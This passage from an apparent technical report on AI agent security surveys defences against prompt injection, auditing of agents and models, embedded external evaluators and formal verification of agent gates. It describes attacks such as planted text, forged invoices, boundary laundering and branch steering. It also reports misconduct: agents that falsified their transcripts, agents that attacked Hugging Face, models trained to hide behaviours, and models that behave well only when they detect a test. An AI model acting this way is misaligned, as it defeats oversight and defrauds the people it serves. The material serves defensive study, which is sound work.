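Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks such as paying bills and answering emails, and reported no successful attacks of the type CaMeL is meant to stop. Narisetty and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

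Other researchers have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *Trident*'s tests on AgentDojo without attacks, CaMeL completed 42.3 per cent of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while undefended agents completed 82.5 and 86.6 per cent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

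The differences probably have several causes, including the choice of model and the way researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any output, so it needs the output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool description to get reasonable results. Even with this addition, CaMeL lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so not seeing the data seems to matter less for better planners.

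Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between an undefended agent and one with labels would count the approvals each needs as well as the tasks it completes. In the usual comparison, the undefended agent gets credit for every completed task, although in practice many companies would make it ask for approval before each consequential action. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action fails the policy. The argument is strong for the invoice agent, because nobody would let an undefended agent send payments unsupervised.

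The lack of successful attacks is also limited evidence of security. Narisetty and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and that most of 12 earlier defences with good scores on fixed attacks later failed more than 90 per cent of the time against attackers who adapted to them. Those defences mostly relied on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. CaMeL's planner never receives that text, so an attacker would have to find a weakness in the interpreter, the labels or the policy. This should be harder, but Narisetty and colleagues found no independent, systematic test of this. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves demonstrated side channels in CaMeL, so labels on values don't close every covert channel.

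CaMeL also applies its policies to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that this makes it hard to express a rule about a whole task, such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". Their extension checks such rules on the finished plan before anything runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of what would go wrong and can try again.

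### When one agent instructs another

Suppose the company divides the work between an agent that reads the mail and another that makes the payments, and each runs CaMeL. The mail agent summarises an invoice and includes the summary in its instructions to the payment agent. The payment agent treats instructions from its user as trusted, and its user here is the mail agent, so the summary loses its untrusted label.

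Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. Text planted in a database caused the last agent to send confidential data to an outsider. They call the failure boundary laundering and prove that under mild assumptions it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with access to untrusted data.

The remedy is to give agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on the output of any tool. The other carries data with its labels attached, which is hidden from the receiving planner. In tests with five models, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately (all through boundary laundering), and none with the two channels. The further loss of performance on AssetOpsBench was modest, at 3.2 percentage points.

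### AIRGuard's runtime labels

CaMeL fixes the plan before reading anything. *AIRGuard* lets the agent read freely and decide as it goes, but checks each action just before it runs. It labels every document, script and tool output with its origin and a level of trust, but these labels do not authorize any action.

Permission comes from a separate record of who granted it, to which agent, for which actions and targets, and for how long. Only a trusted source, such as the user or the company's policy, can grant it. A web page can't, regardless of any claims it contains about itself. A single step may have narrower permission than the whole task but never wider. If an action falls outside the permission, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect the action, run it in a sandbox or block it. It also estimates the risk of each sensitive action and can treat high-risk actions more strictly, but a low risk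 estimate doesn't make up for missing permission.

For the invoice agent, the permission might cover payments to accounts on the supplier list and expire at the end of the day. Even if the agent treated the forged invoice as genuine, the permission would not cover a payment to the new account.

AIRGuard cut the share of successful attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3 to 5.5 per cent on AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks. ARGUS, a defence that checks whether trustworthy evidence justifies each decision, did equally well with this model but much worse with two GPT models. AIRGuard also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed with Sonnet, from 88 to 84 per cent on AgentTrap and from 90 to 72 per cent on another benchmark, which has tasks in fields such as finance and law.

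The researchers also put AIRGuard's rules into the model's instructions without enforcing them. With GPT-5.4-mini, this lowered the success rate of attacks only from 22 to 17 per cent. Enforcing the rules lowered it to 4 per cent.

AIRGuard still let 17 attacks through on the two GPT models. In 11 of them, it failed to classify the decisive action as dangerous. Judgements about whether an action is dangerous are hard to avoid once a single model has read everything. Although AIRGuard records a source for each action, there is no exact way to tell which of the texts in a model's memory influenced a decision. CaMeL avoids this problem because its planner reads only trusted text. CaMeL suits tasks that someone can plan in advance, while AIRGuard suits those where the agent must explore, as long as the company can tolerate an occasional failure.

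### When untrusted data has to influence the action

Some agents have to act on outside content, as an invoice agent must act on invoices. *Trident* distinguishes requests by how much they leave to that content. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to it. "Take care of the caterer's requests for last week's event" specifies the person and the event, but what to do depends on the caterer's email. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything to the email, and no policy can reliably separate the user's wishes from an attacker's. CaMeL does poorly when the plan depends on outside content, completing only 7 to 9 per cent of the tasks on ReplanInject.

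One solution is to write a plan with branches in advance. The Norwell plan has two branches, and the agent pays or doesn't pay depending on the amount on the invoice. A fraudster who knows the right amount could trigger the payment with a forged invoice, but the money would go to Norwell and match the order. If the plan instead told the agent to pay urgent invoices at once and ask an employee about the rest, the fraudster would only have to write "urgent" to avoid the employee.

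Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans need about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Their version of CaMeL kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. It prevented planted text from adding steps, but false information on the screen could still send the agent down a harmful branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do, for example which websites it may contact. The designer must then ensure that every branch is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it.

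*Trident* also lets the plan change while the agent works, but limits how much information from untrusted text reaches the planner. A reader without permissions processes the text, and the planner can send it questions with a fixed set of answers. An answer on whether an email contains an invoice counts as one bit, and an answer on which of three known suppliers sent it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The planner can pass all other content to a tool but cannot read it. A gate adds up the bits and blocks further answers when the total exceeds a budget. The same measure is used for information leaking out through covert channels, but here it limits the information that reaches the planner.

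If the budget for answers is β bits and the budget for signals such as "the call failed" is σ bits, an attacker can bring about at most

2^(β + σ)

different courses of action, given the same user input and the same random choices. The researchers proved this with a machine-checked proof. With both budgets at zero, nothing an attacker writes can change the course of action at all.

In practice, the budgets have to be fairly large. The median ReplanInject task used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow almost 17 million courses of action, and a single bit is enough to choose a harmful one if the policy permits it. In the tests, the budgets were too high to take effect, so the protection came from sealing the text, from the policies and from human approval.

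In *Trident*'s own example, an agent handles a caterer's emailed invoice, and the policies provide most of the protection. Before the agent reads the email, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records. The email can influence which supplier the agent looks up, but the account number must come from the records. The amount has no trusted source, so the gate accepts the figure from the email if it is within the limit. A fraudster could therefore make the company overpay a real supplier by up to $5,000, but could not redirect the money to an account outside the records. Taking the amount from the purchase order would be safer.

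With four models, *Trident* completed 54 to 74 per cent of ReplanInject tasks under attack. No attack succeeded if a person rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and 3 to 5 per cent succeeded if the person approved every request. Real users will be somewhere between these two extremes. They would see about one request per task, and fewer than one in ten would show an attack, which makes it tempting to approve them all.

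People can also approve data instead of actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, it becomes trusted and the agent can do all ten without asking again. Their agent, which can choose between asking for endorsement and asking for approval, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES on AgentDojo. But an endorsement covers everything in the email, including any sentence the user overlooked. It is safer to approve each payment separately, with the account and its origin displayed.

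### Who assigns the labels

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the initial labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues regard the assignment of labels as part of the trusted base and criticise designers for paying it too little attention. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so an employee who pastes a supplier's email into a request turns untrusted text into trusted text. They also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. *Trident* instead treats every source as untrusted unless an administrator has declared otherwise. At the start of each task, it also treats anything that agents wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted, so a false entry cannot become trusted by being saved in a company file.

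Digital signatures can help, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known author could justify looser restrictions. A signature shows who sent an invoice and that nobody has altered it, but a genuine supplier can still send a false one. Suppose Norwell bills the company for paper it never delivered. The account is on the supplier list, the amount matches the order, and every value comes from a source entitled to supply it. To stop this payment, the policy must also require evidence from the warehouse, rather than from Norwell, that the paper arrived.

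## What can auditing catch, and when?

Without a rule that requires confirmation from the warehouse, Norwell's false invoice passes every check and the company pays it. Someone may still discover the fraud later by comparing the month's payments with the delivery reports. That comparison is an audit, an examination of recorded actions, of a model or of a containment system to find breaches or weaknesses. Whether the finding comes in time depends largely on what the auditor examines:

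| Object | Who usually audits it | What they see | When a finding comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | The company's finance or security staff, with software that searches the records | Logs, bank statements, transcripts of the agent's work | After the action, and often after the harm |
| Model | The developer's researchers or outside evaluators | Its answers to tests, sometimes its internal activity and training data | Before the harm, if the audit precedes release |
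| Containment system | Security engineers or outside evaluators | Code, settings, the results of attempts to get through | Before the harm, if the audit precedes use |

### Records that show tampering

An audit of records is worth little if whoever caused a breach can edit the record afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. The logging software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it. If eᵢ is the entry with number i and H is the hash function, then

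hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

so every hash depends on all the entries up to that point.

A toy version shows the effect. Let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the payment in euros, divide by 997 and keep the remainder, starting from zero. Suppose the agent makes payments of €400, €950 and €900, and someone later changes the €950 in the log to €250:

| Entry | True log | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
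| 1 | €400 | 400 | €400 | 400 |
| 2 | €950 | 389 | €250 | 686 |
| 3 | €900 | 995 | €900 | 232 |

A forger who changes only the amount leaves an entry that doesn't match its hash. A forger who also recomputes the later hashes gets a log that looks consistent but ends in 232 instead of 995, so an auditor who wrote down 995 can see that something has changed. The auditor must therefore keep the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as on the auditor's own computer. With the toy rule, a forger could easily find other amounts that lead to 995. Real hash functions have so many possible values that nobody can do this in practice.

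The copies also have to be recent. If the software sends the auditor the latest hash every evening, someone who breaks in during the afternoon can rewrite that day's entries unnoticed, but not those from earlier days.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones and can't show an action that nobody recorded, so it matters who writes the log. An agent that keeps its own log could record a payment it never made, and METR's inquiry into the July 2026 incident found transcripts that agents had falsified. It is safer for the action gate to write each entry when it makes a decision, as Faramesh does with its decision records.

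Payments that bypass the gate would still be missing from its log. To find them, the auditor needs a record that someone else keeps. If the gate's log has 4,167 payments for the month and the bank statement has 4,168, one payment did not pass through the gate. No outsider keeps a similar list of the files an agent has read, so an auditor is less likely to notice if the log of those files has a gap.

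### How many records to examine

Employees can't read everything, so they often check a random sample. If an auditor examines a fraction f of the records and k of them are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad record is very nearly

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose 5 of 10,000 actions are bad. An auditor who examines 5 per cent of them at random has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, of finding any. Examining 45 per cent raises this to about 95 per cent, but that means reading 4,500 records, and the chance that the sample contains all five bad actions is still under 2 per cent (0.45⁵). Missing some may not matter if the five are payments to the same fraudulent account, because an auditor who finds one can search for the others, but finding one of five unrelated mistakes doesn't help to locate the rest.

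The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad action in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of them, the chance of detection with the smaller sample falls to about 18 per cent.

Small samples are more likely to catch a problem that continues. If five of a company's 10,000 monthly payments are bad, an auditor who examines 5 per cent of payments each month has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad payment within a year, though the company may have made 60 by then.

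Ranking the actions by risk can greatly reduce the number an auditor needs to read. Suppose software scores all 10,000 actions, for example by whether the supplier is new or the amount unusual, and the auditor examines the 500 with the highest scores. If each of the five bad actions has an even chance of being among those 500, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent, slightly better than with the random sample of 4,500. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for further incidents also began with this kind of automatic screening.

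This calculation treats the five actions as independent. If they belong to one fraud, they probably look alike, so the software may rank all of them highly or none. In the extreme case, the chance of finding any is 50 per cent. A fraudster who knows what raises the score will also keep it low by sending small invoices in the name of an old supplier, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample random. With 400 top-ranked actions and 100 drawn from the rest, an auditor has about a 5 per cent chance each month of finding any of five bad actions that the software ranked low, and about 47 per cent over a year.

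Even a complete audit comes too late if the harm cannot be undone. The bank may be unable to recover money from a fraudster's account, and the company cannot take back a competitor's prices once a supplier has read them. Such actions need a check beforehand, and the gate can use the same risk scores to select which ones to hold for approval. At 200 payments a day, holding the riskiest 5 per cent would give an employee ten to review. The company could also queue every payment for a day before the bank sends it, so that an auditor who finds a bad one in that time can cancel it.

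### Searching a model for planted behaviour

A developer would rather find a harmful tendency in a model before the model acts. How well auditors do this is hard to measure, because nobody knows what is hidden in an ordinary model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *AuditBench* by planting the behaviours themselves.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from fictional documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of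 discouraging confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could give the target model standing instructions and talk to it, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours the target might have. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools.

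| Auditor's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which may reveal something it would hide in a conversation. This tool helped the agent only when another model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it did no better than with conversation alone.

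Access to a model's internals helped only modestly. Five tools for reading or altering the target's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Auditors also need skill in using such tools. The researchers noticed that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still fail to help the agent, which might use it too little, mistake noise for evidence or draw no conclusion from what it found.

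How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. If the overall figure of 58.0 per cent weights every model equally, the average for models that had learned from conversations must be about 31 per cent. A developer doesn't know which group a real hidden tendency would resemble, so the higher figures are a poor guide to what an audit would catch.

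Different methods also found different behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Combining methods may therefore be worthwhile even when one has a lower average.

These success rates ignore false findings, so a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. If each successful run contained one correct guess, 100 runs with the best tool would produce 1,000 guesses for somebody to investigate, and 942 of them would be wrong. The agent also knew that there was a behaviour to find, so its results don't show how often it would report a problem in a harmless model. Both models are now old. A stronger auditor might do better, but its targets would also be more capable of hiding something.

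### When the model recognises the test

The AuditBench models had learned not to admit their behaviour, but they still showed it when audited. A flattering model, for example, flattered the auditor as it would any user. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit would be much harder to catch.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real situations, recognises a share a of tests and always behaves well in those. The auditor then observes a rate of

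p(1 − a)

If p is 2 per cent and the model recognises three-quarters of the tests, the auditor will measure 0.5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the error. To correct it, the auditor would have to know how often the model recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic has published hardly any estimates of this effect on behaviour for Mythos 5.2.

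Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI that demonstrated how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is now looking at OpenAI's own everyday use of its models as well as at tests. In everyday use there is no test for a model to recognise, although it may still suspect one, and the auditor sees how it acts in the setting that matters. Records of real use are therefore better evidence than tests, whose results may not carry over. But tests give evidence earlier, and records of real actions may arrive too late to prevent harm.

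### Auditing the containment system

Containment can be broken even when the model behaves well and the record shows no incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, all of those chats lacked a safeguard. Even if each chat was harmless, the company was relying on a filter that was not running. To find such a fault, an auditor has to check the settings or send a forbidden request and see whether the system stops it. The escape tests by Trail of Bits were audits of this kind.

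The company that runs a system is best placed to audit it, but it also has reasons to overlook bad news. Outside evaluators have less reason to do so, but they see only what the company shows them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through a software interface and had access to its unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

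Anthropic had let METR see more of the reasoning behind Anthropic's safety claims. For a review in October of the previous year, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) also had Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Both times, METR was mainly checking an argument that the company had already written.

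### Evaluators inside the companies

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

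EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
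| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within predefined categories, and decides what belongs there | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
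| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives Transluce, which says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in OpenAI's internal tests. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so people with authority over the company will at least see the results withheld from the public.

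METR also plans to examine both a model and its containment at OpenAI. According to the plan, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A further assessment, agreed only provisionally, would test the monitors.

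Former insiders and other safety researchers objected to OpenAI's conditions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Limited access to employees handicaps an auditor, because employees know about problems that were never logged. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

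An evaluator may also be allowed to see evidence that it cannot publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the predefined categories in its October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

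Access made a difference to the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this conclusion on 5 November, nearly four months later. That was too late to affect how the company used those models in the meantime, though it could still improve the next assessment.

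Companies may want further delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked assessors to allow time to fix what they find. This is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a judgement about how risky a model is, which the company cannot fix by keeping it quiet.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold suggests that it can contradict Anthropic, but doesn't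 resolve the concern about authority. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company created, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so.

Auditors also need expertise and common methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods, and that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. For example, an audit of only the invoice agent's language model would not reveal whether the agent's gate works. Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help such evaluators by 15 December 2026, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. Legal rights of access would address Gyges's objection more directly than a larger team would, because the company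 could not withdraw that access.

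## What is proved when the software around an AI is formally verified?

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved. The proof covers even the cases nobody thought of, whereas an audit of the action gate finds faults only in the cases someone tries.

Nobody knows how to prove much of this kind about the invoice agent's language model. It contains billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can state exactly what it should write in reply to every possible email. The gate is a better candidate for proof because it is ordinary software, short enough to read, and a few exact rules describe its purpose. It also stays the same when the company switches to a more capable model, so a proof about it doesn't get weaker as models improve.

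### A payment limit

Suppose the agent may spend at most €10,000 a day. A proof that the gate enforces this limit uses four terms:

- The *state* is what the gate remembers between requests. Here it is a single number s, the total paid so far today, which starts at zero.
- An *action* is a request from the agent. Here it is pay(a), where a is a positive whole number of euros.
- An *event* is what the gate sends to the outside world in response, either a payment of a euros or nothing.
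- An *invariant* is a statement about the state that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here it is s ≤ 10,000.

If s + a ≤ 10,000, the gate sends the payment and changes s to s + a. Otherwise it sends nothing and leaves s unchanged.

The proof is by induction. At the start of the day s is 0, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds before some request. If the gate pays, the new total is s + a, which the gate has just checked is at most 10,000. If the gate refuses, the total doesn't change. Either way the invariant still holds, so it holds after any number of requests.

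Testing could not establish this, because 10,000 possible amounts and 20 requests in a day give 10⁸⁰ possible sequences. The proof needs only two cases because it covers one arbitrary step, and it holds however the agent chose the amount *a*.

The company wants to limit the money it sends, but s is only a number in the gate's memory. The proof therefore needs a second invariant, that s equals the sum of the payments sent. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each payment adds its amount, a, to both. Together, the two invariants limit how much money can leave the account.

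It also matters that a is positive. If the gate accepted negative amounts, a request for −€5,000 would lower s by 5,000 and both invariants would still hold. But if the bank ignored the negative payment, the agent could send out €15,000 in a day.

The proof also treats checking the total and updating it as one step, so a real gate must not check two payments at once. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a gate for such limits and verified its core in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. The gate deducts each call from the agent's allowance before the tool runs, so even a failed call counts. Their proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time and that a Python program correctly translates each call for the verified core.

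A gate that refuses everything would also satisfy both invariants, so Shivakumar and colleagues check separately whether a policy change preserves legitimate work. In their example, an agent may delete two items, A and B, once each. The gate searches its permissions in order, and B's comes first. Someone then widens B's permission to cover either item. If the agent deletes A first, the gate uses up the widened permission, and only A's own permission remains. The agent can then delete A again, which was forbidden before the change, but can't delete B, which was allowed. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test their method. It certified all 21 that preserved the intended work and none of the 30 that didn't.

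### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney apply this kind of argument to an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. They use Dafny, another programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure with no code inside that may return any value of the type "action", which programmers call *havoc*. This way, the proof covers every action of that type the AI could request.

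They describe the framework as a transition system

(S, A, E, s⁰, →)

with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of events E, a starting state s⁰ and a set of permitted steps. A step s —a/e→ s′ means that action a in state s can produce event e and lead to state s′. Every action must have at least one possible step in every state. If the framework rejects an action, the event is one with no outside effect.

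The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step. For the payment limit, Π is true if the event is not a payment or if the day's total after the payment is at most €10,000.

One such system is the abstract specification M, which is as simple as possible. The other is the concrete system I, which has the details of the working software. For the invoice agent, M could store only the total s, while I could store a list of the day's payments and add them up whenever a request arrives.

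Two relations connect the systems. R pairs states, and here it pairs a total s with any list that adds up to s. Q pairs events, such as "pay €400" with a full bank request for €400 that includes an account number and a reference. The concrete system *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- *Start*: R pairs the two starting states. An empty list adds up to zero.
- *Step*: whenever R pairs the current states and I takes a step, M can take a step for the same action. Q must pair the two events, and R must pair the two new states.
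- *Safety*: if M's step satisfies its policy Π_M, then I's matching step satisfies its own policy Π_I.

Suppose a bug makes the software drop the oldest payment from the list whenever it adds an eleventh. The listed payments then no longer add up to s, so the step condition fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem is that if M satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies Π_I at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

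The reason is that every run of the concrete system has a matching run of M. The start condition pairs the two starting states, and the step condition provides an abstract step for each concrete one, always with the action the AI chose. The resulting run of M satisfies Π_M because M does so for every sequence of actions. By the safety condition, the corresponding result then holds for I.

Having two systems keeps each part of the proof manageable. The proof that M is safe is a short induction like the one for the payment limit, and a person can read M to see what it guarantees. The complications of the real software matter only in the proof of refinement. Dafny checks both parts and the theorem itself.

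A corollary extends the result to the running system's external effects. They all satisfy the policy if each one corresponds to a modelled event. A proof in Dafny cannot establish this condition, because the condition concerns the computer on which the software runs.

### PocketFlow, with proofs written by AI

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. In PocketFlow, an agent is a network of steps, and a central loop runs one step after another. The researchers verified this loop for an interface with four types of action. They proved three things for every sequence of actions:

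- Each file that the agent reads has a path that starts with the name of its working folder.
- Each tool that it calls is on an allowlist.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set maximum.

The property about files depends on how the program compares paths. Compared as plain text, "/invoices-old/march" starts with "/invoices", although it is in a different folder. The software must first convert paths to a canonical form and compare whole folder names for the proof to give the protection a user would expect.

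Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reasoning and wrote the specifications and proofs. When Dafny rejected a proof, the system could revise it and try again. The researchers ran the system four times, on one agent that reads files and another that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

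An AI's mistakes in a proof are mostly harmless because Dafny rejects faulty proofs. Mistakes in a specification are more dangerous because Dafny will accept a correct proof of a useless statement. An AI that has seen the code might describe what the code does and call that safe. To prevent this, the part of the system that writes the safety property is given only the interface and a general template, not the code.

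Each specification must also pass three gates, which in this case are quality checks before the final proof:

- *Resolution*: Dafny can read the text, and its types are consistent.
- *Vacuity*: Dafny rejects a version whose proofs are empty and whose invariant has lost nearly all its content. If it accepted this version, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- *Discrimination*: Dafny rejects a version into which an AI has inserted a plausible error.

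The gates missed one kind of empty specification. The template had a list of tool calls but no list of retrieved documents, the items that mattered for the document agent. When the AI could not see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the allowlist rule applied to documents. In an experiment where it could see the code, it noticed the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded call is on the allowlist was then true because there were no recorded calls. This version passed all three gates, and Dafny verified it. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

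### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted base of the verified framework has these parts:

- the policy, and the relations that connect the abstract states and events to the concrete ones
- the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework
- the program that turns the model's text into a typed action, and a small piece of code that passes the action on
- Dafny's proof checker and its compiler, which translates the verified program into Python

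The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, its training or its instructions, but it does require Python, the operating system and the hardware to work correctly, and the proof doesn't model these. Moon and Varshney tested the translated program with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests are useful evidence that the compiler is correct, but they don't prove it.

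It is reasonable to worry about Dafny, because nobody has proved its standard tools correct and researchers have found errors in both the checker and the compiler (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*). Some were soundness errors, which can let a false claim through. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan built verified replacements that support part of the language. Their compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, whose own verified compiler produces machine code. They have run 18 example programs this way, including a binary search, but a framework would have to stay within the supported part of Dafny to benefit.

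The assumption that all effects go through the framework is again the principle of complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this principle from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) and explains that it holds only if the agent has no other way to act. In the paper's example, an agent can delete or send messages while a tool is reading the same mailbox. The tool's effects then depend on what the agent does in the meantime, so a proof about the tool alone no longer describes what happens. The paper therefore analyses how a tool runs while none of the agent's processes is running. Sandboxes have to provide this isolation, and several failed to do so in 2026.

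### When the agent needs a command line

Like Bhattarai and Vu's menu of actions, a verified framework guarantees very little if one of the actions is "run this command". Moon and Varshney recommend narrow interfaces for this reason, but a coding agent can't do its job with only four types of action.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) judges commands by their effects instead. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the real files and holds back its network traffic. It records the command's requests to the kernel and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. A policy engine written in Lean then decides whether to make the file changes permanent and release the traffic.

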